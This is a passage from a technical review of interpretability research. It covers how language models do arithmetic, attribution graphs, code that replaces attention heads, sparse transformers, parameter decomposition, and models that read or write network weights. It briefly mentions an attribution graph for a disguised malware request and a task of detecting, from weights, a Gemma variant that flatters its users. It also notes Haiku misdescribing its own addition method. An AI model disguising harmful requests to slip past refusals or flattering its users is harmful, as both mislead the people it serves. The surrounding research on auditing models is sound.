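Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations, with numbers up to 300. Llama3-8B, the model they studied most, got 97% of additions right. GPT-J got only 23% right on this wider range, without the instruction that Kantamneni and Tegmark added to its prompts.

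Llama's circuit was found by replacing one component's output at a time with its output on another problem. For addition, six attention heads and the MLPs were enough to recover 97% of the score the full model gives the right answer. Three of the heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5%, are enough for this.

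Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. They also checked which answers its output promotes. Four of the addition neurons in Llama3-8B look like this:

| Layer | Pattern that activates the neuron | Answers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Sums between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| 31 | Sums whose tens digit is 6 | 164, 163, 464 |
| 17 | Input numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792 |
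| 16 | Small input numbers | 922, 169, 322 |

The last two neurons respond to the input numbers rather than the sum. Such neurons often supply information to later layers instead of promoting the answer directly.

Each of these rules is too crude to give an answer alone, but their effects add up. For example, the answer to 226 − 68 is 158. One real neuron promotes results between 150 and 180. Suppose a second promotes numbers ending in 8 and a third promotes results between 130 and 160. If each adds one point, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

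The researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with the inputs that a rule predicts, and there were many rules to try. The interventions are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The researchers also switched off neurons whose rules matched a particular problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true at every stage of training they tested, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

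### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Because single neurons often have no single meaning, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, replaced them with other units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. At layer $\ell$ it computes

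$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

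The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs but keeps the original attention layers. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, on which it was more than 80% confident. For Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

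A replacement that is wrong this often can't stand in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output and add it back as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in normalization at the values that the original model computed. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. With everything else frozen, the input to each feature $t$ is a simple sum:

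$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each term is the contribution of one earlier feature, token or error node $s$. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. Removing the least important nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

An error node has no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where its contribution comes from. In one example, a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one place to another. The exact match comes from adding the errors back, so it isn't evidence that the features work as the original model does. To check that, the researchers changed features and compared the effects in both models. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer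 later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, according to the paper.

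### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The graph for 36 + 59 is one of the successes. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third path of intermediate precision also contributes.

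Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change but couldn't reliably predict the new digit.

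The features that combine a 6 with a 9 work like entries in an addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step without also responding to a wrong sum. A feature that reads two numbers computes one quantity from each, adds the two quantities, and responds if the total is positive. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others is too, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore has to detect narrower combinations first, which a later feature can then combine.

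Haiku also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year ending in 5. When they replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. These features look like part of a subroutine that the model can use in different contexts, although the researchers don't know what triggers addition in a citation.

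When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer showed the same parallel paths as before. A model's own account of its method therefore can't replace extracting the method from its weights.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the difference between the two accounts comes from what the researchers chose to describe. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in $a+b$ also responds to sums with a certain last digit. The straight line and the wave of period 100 indicate rough size, as Nikankin and colleagues' range rules do. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with both earlier accounts and found high-precision and low-precision versions of the wave method. They also found that rules feed into other rules, and suggested calling the result a "Graph of Heuristics". *Arithmetic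 in the Wild* (2026) brings the two descriptions closer by finding that, in Llama, the small set of neurons important for addition falls into groups by wave period.

The accounts only partly agree. Some of Haiku's important features respond to answers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and these features have no simple description as waves. Nikankin and colleagues likewise regard waves as only part of the mechanism. In the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain, they expect the MLPs to multiply sines and cosines, whereas Haiku's graph shows something like a table of digit sums. The table may be how a transcoder represents a multiplication, or Haiku may work differently from GPT-J. Nobody has yet tried the obvious test, which is to apply all three methods to one model on the same problems.

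Models are also likely to differ in how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether waves appear depends on how the models split numbers into tokens. When an answer takes several three-digit tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1000, which favours circles. When the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and the result depends on the training algorithm. The three main studies focused on short sums, so their findings may not carry over to long ones.

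On longer problems, a model may also need to carry digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer learned multiplication with an explicit internal representation of the carry. According to the paper, this is compatible with language models using rules of thumb, because their training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as still an open problem.

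### Programs that would include the errors

The helix account explains the most common kind of mistake in GPT-J. When the model gives a wrong number, it is too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, but the answer was no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits required a carry. They then found that the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. A simple calculation shows why this makes 10 the likeliest error. If each of the four circles contributes the cosine of its angle error with equal weight, the scores are:

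| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4.00 |
| Wrong by 10 | 3.81 |
| Wrong by 1 | 1.12 |
| Wrong by 5 | −0.05 |

The circles also give high scores to answers that are off by 90 or 100, but the straight-line part of the helix can separate these from the correct answer. GPT-J's scores tend to fall as answers get larger, which explains why its mistakes are more often too low than too high.

A program based on these cosines, with the straight-line part to rule out distant answers, would always pick the right answer. To reproduce GPT-J's errors, which occur on 19.5% of sums, it would also need the small irregularities that make a wrong answer score highest on particular sums. The formulas for individual neurons might include some of these irregularities, but they are long. Each has 27 fitted constants, so 4,587 neurons need about 124,000, plus nearly 19 million output weights taken from GPT-J.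 If the formulas keep 75% of the performance of neurons that complete 80% of prompts, they get about 60% right. A table of GPT-J's answers to all 10,000 sums would be far shorter and would match every error, but it wouldn't explain how GPT-J adds or cover numbers above 99.

The rules of thumb could also become code:

```
scores = [0] * 1000
for rule in rules:
    if rule.matches(a, b):
        for c in rule.answers:
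            scores[c] += rule.weight
answer = scores.index(max(scores))
```

Nikankin and colleagues didn't build such a program, so their 97% for addition measures how well the selected components work with their real weights, not how well the written rules would work in their place. They also selected the components using only problems that the model answers correctly. When they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons supported the right answer slightly less. Correct answers thus differ from wrong ones in the exact strength of each neuron, which all-or-nothing rules leave out.

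An attribution graph reproduces the model's answer to a prompt, right or wrong, but only with the error nodes and attention patterns recorded on that prompt. To use the graph on a new sum, one would have to run the original model first.

Errors on longer sums seem to have another cause. *Close enough?* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which wrong digits in long additions tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A program could include this boundary in one line, but it would also have to reproduce the noise to make the same mistakes on the same sums.

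## Rewriting parts of language models as code or sparse circuits

Even a complete account of how a language model adds numbers would leave most of the model unexplained. Some researchers therefore try to describe what each part of the model does on any text, instead of how the model does a particular task. They hope the descriptions will eventually combine to explain the whole model.

### Python in place of attention patterns

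An attention head's pattern is a table with one row and one column for each token. Each token's row shows how the head divides its attention at that token. The head normally computes this table from queries and keys. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python functions that predict the table from the text alone.

Hayes and colleagues first ran the model under study on simple children's stories and recorded every head's attention. For each head, they put the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In the prompt for one head in GPT-2's first layer, for example, the attention weight from the word "smile" to itself is 0.993. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a function to reproduce the head's pattern. The researchers showed Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, asked for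 one revision, and kept the version that did better on new sentences.

A function for a head that always attends to the first token could look like this:

```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    attention = np.zeros((n, n))
    attention[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, attention
```

To score a function, they compare its table $\hat{A}$ with the head's real table $A$ using intersection over union:

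$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head reads "Lily smiled happily" and the function above tries to predict its attention.

| Attention from | Real head | Function | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smiled | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| happily | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

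The overlap is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. This is lower than the share of attention the function puts on the right tokens (2.5 out of 3, or 83%), because the measure counts misplaced attention twice, once where it should be and once where it is. The first row is always right, since the first token in a model like GPT-2 can attend only to itself.

Hayes and colleagues wrote one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150. They then tried the programs on other heads and recorded the best overlap for each head, which averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. The programs fit BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, much less well. An appendix to the paper gives lower average best overlaps of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the figures need some caution.

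### Which heads the code can replace

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. According to the appendix, TinyLlama's heads had an average overlap of just 28% with the programs written for them. Claude was therefore poor at working out what a particular head does, and most of the success came from searching a large library for general patterns. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs aren't very complex.

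Many attention heads attend mostly to the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to fetch still has to attend somewhere. Heads often use the first token for this, and researchers call it an attention sink. A program can easily predict such a head's attention weights, but deleting the head may also do little harm.

Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by substituting them for heads in the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16%. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting the same heads raised perplexity more than replacing them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads replaced are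 largely attention sinks.

They also tried programs from the wrong category, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. Deleting heads is a better baseline, because a wrong program adds information from the wrong tokens while a deleted head adds nothing. Comparing against wrong programs therefore makes the correct programs look better than they are.

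On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their accuracy with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced by programs. But in GPT-2, deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone, so accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that the programs are right. Each test also had only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

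The result is executable code, but it covers a small part of the model. A program determines where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what information the head moves. The MLPs are unchanged. In GPT-2, the query and key matrices hold a sixth of the weights in each layer, so replacing them in a quarter of the heads replaces about 4% of the weights across all layers.

Some of the code isn't fully explicit either, because the programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library that uses trained networks to analyse grammar. A head in a late layer works with vectors that earlier layers have processed, but its program has to start from the text. If the head responds to something the model has inferred about the story, the program would have to infer it too.

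### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new language models designed to be easier to explain. Like Friedman and colleagues, they restricted the network before training, but they restricted its components much less. Their main requirement was that most weights be zero.

After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few slots in the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many slots. They also let only a quarter of the activations be non-zero. A dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights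 don't have to store this.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the next token has two plausible values, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze each activation outside the circuit at its average value.

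These circuits are much more detailed than a list of heads and MLPs. Each node is one neuron, one entry in a query, key or value vector, or one slot that a component reads or writes. Each edge is one non-zero weight.

### Closing a string with nine weights

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To close the string in `print("hello")`, the model has to track whether the string began with a double or a single quotation mark. The first MLP turns the opening token into two numbers.

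| Opening token | "Quote detector" | "Quote type" | Closing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | `')` |

An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. At the end of the string, its query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote token, whether single or double, and copies the quote type to the last position. A positive value raises the score of the double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

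The whole mechanism would fit in one line of Python, but the method produces only the circuit, and a person has to write the code. Gao and colleagues studied the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. In this circuit, 41 edges connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of these edges, so the other 32 may serve other purposes.

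A circuit for closing nested lists shows why such an explanation is useful. The model must output `]` at the end of a simple list and `]]` at the end of a list inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would confuse the model. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The full model did fail on long nested lists. It also closed a simple list with a double bracket when they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they too rely on some kind of average.

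### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same loss on Python code. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense matrices, and scattered non-zero weights waste most of that capacity. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect these models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They suggest building sparse models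 up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same mechanisms in more capable dense models.

A more direct approach is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its residual stream and that of a four-layer dense model before each attention layer and MLP. They trained the sparse model and bridges to keep predictions close to the dense model's when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

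They then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has directions that correspond to the sparse model's signals, but the two models may compute those signals with different circuits.

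The circuits cover only the tasks researchers chose, which are a tiny part of predicting Python code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) automatically tests whether individual weights have an interpretable role, without first choosing a task. In sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had one, far more than in dense models. Explaining each weight would cover more of a model than a collection of circuits does, but researchers would still have to work out how the weights combine.

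### Splitting weights into parts

Training a sparse model avoids a problem with dense models, in which the same weights take part in many unrelated computations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original, so that only a few parts matter on any one input.

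The network from the first section that stores five features in two dimensions is a simple example. Its matrix has two rows and five columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is the direction for one feature. The matrix splits naturally into five matrices, each keeping one column and filling the others with zeros. If only the second feature is present, the network's output depends only on the second matrix, so removing any or all of the other four doesn't change it. Standard matrix factorization would give two matrices instead of five, because the original matrix's columns have only two dimensions, and neither would correspond to a single feature.

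Toy models like this provided known answers for checking the method. Parameter decomposition recovered the intended mechanisms when features overlapped and when a mechanism was spread over several layers. Researchers later used it to find an induction head in a transformer trained on an artificial task.

A part that spans a whole network takes as much memory as the network itself. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split each weight matrix separately into simpler pieces:

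$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

The vector $V_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads from, and $U_c$ is the direction it writes to. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The method weakens pieces at random to test whether they matter.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made this test harder to pass and applied it to a complete language model. Its version is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

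### The training objective

VPD trains a second network to estimate how necessary each piece is at each token. This estimate, $g_c$, runs from 0 (the piece can go) to 1 (the piece must stay). The method then replaces the model's weights with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and compares the model's predictions before and after. A piece with $g_c = 1$ keeps its full strength. A piece with $g_c = 0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the predictions should still stay the same. Whatever remains of the original matrix after the split counts as an extra piece that is never necessary.

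Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the predictions change. In one, an optimizer searches for the strengths $m_c$ that change the predictions most, and in the other, the strengths are random. The third term favours using few pieces on each input, and the fifth keeps the remainder small.

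The fourth term penalizes combining unrelated jobs in one piece. A piece that is fully necessary at $N$ tokens adds $N\log_2(1+N)$ to the term, before averaging over the batch. One piece necessary at 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970, while two pieces, each necessary at a different 500 tokens, add about 8,970 in total.

The adversarial test matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes every supposedly unnecessary piece at once would treat both as unnecessary. VPD has to keep both because removing either one alone changes the score.

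The test also rules out a kind of lookup table. Without it, the method could create a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's answer on that text and is switched off for all others. These pieces would match the model's answers on the training data perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from them. VPD requires the predictions to stay the same when these pieces are switched on for other texts, and they generally wouldn't.

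### A language model with 67 million weights

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on general text and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights. Most of the rest are in the embedding matrix, which they did not decompose.

The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one piece in the second layer's value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one in the same layer's key matrix responds to the word "it". When the researchers allowed more pieces, the extra ones went unused. By contrast, transcoders, the replacement MLPs behind the attribution graphs in the previous section, kept splitting their features into narrower ones as they grew.

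The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
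| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 increases perplexity by about 26%. That is a moderate increase for an account that includes every attention and MLP matrix, and text produced with only the necessary pieces still resembles the original model's. But a model given only about an eighth of the original training would predict as well as those pieces do.

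The pieces are less reliable when someone searches for strengths that disrupt the predictions. After 20 steps of searching, the predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on the measure used in training. After 320 steps, they differed by 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces have very large effects. Full resistance to such searches may be the wrong goal, because a thorough search can also exploit random noise in circuits that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough.

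The resulting list of parts isn't much shorter than the original. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers to describe in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so 10,000 pieces need between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. But a person studying a particular token can focus on about 2% of the pieces.

In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token and direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention across the heads. If this is typical, writing a separate program for each head would describe the same mechanism several times.

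### Six pieces or 150

To see how the pieces work together, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the words "The princess lost". The model predicted "her" as the next word with probability 0.586. They then searched for the pieces responsible for this prediction, once with the adversarial test and once without.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with these pieces alone | Probability under adversarial test |
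|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two simple paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other recognises the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. These paths explain only part of the model's computation. The six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a sign that they are incomplete. They leave out the computations that favour other words and the ones that suppress those words.

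Another prompt required the model to close an angle bracket in "< u , v >". When the researchers removed the original model's pieces that write the third attention layer's output, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.547 to 0.02. Yet a 14-piece circuit found without the adversarial test still predicted the bracket correctly, just as the six-piece circuit predicted "her". The circuit that passed a limited version of the test had 158 pieces, and the researchers interpreted only some of them.

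Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. It could affect the circuits of Gao and colleagues too, who also keep a few nodes and freeze the rest. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit ruins the model's performance on the corresponding task, so the circuit is necessary, but this doesn't establish that it includes everything the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits wouldn't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs.

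### Editing the parts, and running them

Someone who understands a piece should be able to change the model by changing that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and altered the direction it writes to. The model then tended to complete emoticons with an "o", as in ":o". They had deliberately chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when it adjusted only a single piece associated with German.

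The list of pieces and the graphs connecting them are not readable code that can replace the model. Like the attribution graphs for Haiku, these graphs can't produce an answer on new text without the original model. The pieces can run inside the transformer, but the network that selects the necessary ones is another transformer, and it needs the original model's internal activations.

A program would also need a simple description of how pieces interact at the MLP neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues found preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but they haven't yet written any of them as an explicit algorithm.

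The 67-million-weight model appears to be the largest language model for which anyone has published a decomposition of all the attention and MLP matrices. Earlier work had decomposed a single layer of GPT-2. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". No one knows yet whether the number of necessary pieces per token stays manageable in such models. The graph for one pronoun already had 150 pieces, and the researchers did not explain all of it.

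## Language models that write and read the weights of other networks

Bushnaq and colleagues needed a specialised method and a team of researchers to explain a few predictions of one small language model. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about giving such work to a general-purpose language model. They gave the weights of other networks to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and asked it in plain language what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have.

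The eight experiments gave Astra very different amounts of help. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) summarises them and then repeats them with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car into a ramp and stalls | Weights as text | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
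| Write networks that play Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix | Game rules and source code | Scores of 517, 53 and 53 |
| Name the training language of three small language models and find the heads that copy text | Weights and Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads right in all three |
| Tell which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M flatters its users | Weights, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 from weights, 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |
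| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of equal size |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | From 7.9% to 48.1% on the MATH-500 test |

Most of these results rest on one to four attempts, and the post gives no grading rules. Other researchers began repeating the experiments within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day effort at the Alan Turing Institute in London to repeat the experiments and test what the original left out.

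### A Breakout network and the program inside it

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the board to bounce a ball against bricks. The network takes 600 numbers as input, six for each square of a 10 × 10 board, has two hidden layers of 32 units each, and chooses among six actions. Astra wrote the network's 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. In three new runs, Goworek and colleagues got networks that scored 514, 550 and 307.

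Astra might have reproduced such a network from its training data. To rule this out, the researchers made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both.

The MIT post compares Astra with a network of the same size that scored only 25 after 500 million training steps. This comparison probably overstates how well Astra does against trained networks. Goworek and colleagues point to another group's trained network that scored about 679, although the two setups may differ.

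Only 815 of the weights in the MIT group's Breakout network are non-zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. In outline, the strategy is:

```
target = landing_column(ball, direction)
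if target < paddle:
    move_left()
elif target > paddle:
    move_right()
else:
    stay()
```

The weights into the second layer are between 200 and 1,000, which makes its units act as switches. For example, a unit might apply tanh to its total, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With a weight of 200, inputs of 1 and 2 both give an output of 1, to as many digits as a computer normally stores. With a weight of 0.08, the median in a trained Breakout network, the outputs are 0.080 and 0.159, and later layers may depend on the difference. An `if` statement can exactly replace the unit with the larger weight, but not the one with the smaller weight.

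Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network back into Python. Both had the weights and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, as the network did. They also matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights. Even when told nothing about the game, the two models produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs. The models did equally well on Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1, so the programs also reproduced the flaws of bad networks.

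This is the most complete decompilation by a general-purpose model so far, but all four networks began as explicit strategies. A language model built a program into each one, as a compiler such as Tracr does.

### Code first, then weights

Goworek and colleagues also asked several models to write the same strategy as Python code, to find out whether a model that writes a bad network lacks a good strategy or has one but can't turn it into weights. The table gives average scores.

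| Model | Released | Breakout, code | Breakout, weights | Asterix, code | Asterix, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

By July, models could write good strategies as code, and two months later Astra could turn them into weights while keeping half to two thirds of the score. Each code score comes from one program, while most of the network scores come from three to five networks. Opus 5.5's average of 112 for Breakout includes two runs that used up their output limit before writing any weights, and its one finished network scored 336. Models are improving so quickly that a failure by one from early 2026 is weak evidence about current ones. GPT-5.6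 Sol, which couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself, could already decompile Astra's.

Many tasks have no such strategy to write down. For example, nobody can list the rules that separate a badly handwritten 4 from a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions, without showing it any images.

| Classifier | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| Astra's networks, average of three | 49.6% |
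| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed the first layer to detect strokes, loops and patches of ink, and the second to match them with several hand-designed variants of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. They still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Astra can therefore turn a rough idea of what digits look like into working weights, though that idea is much less accurate than what networks learn from training on the images.

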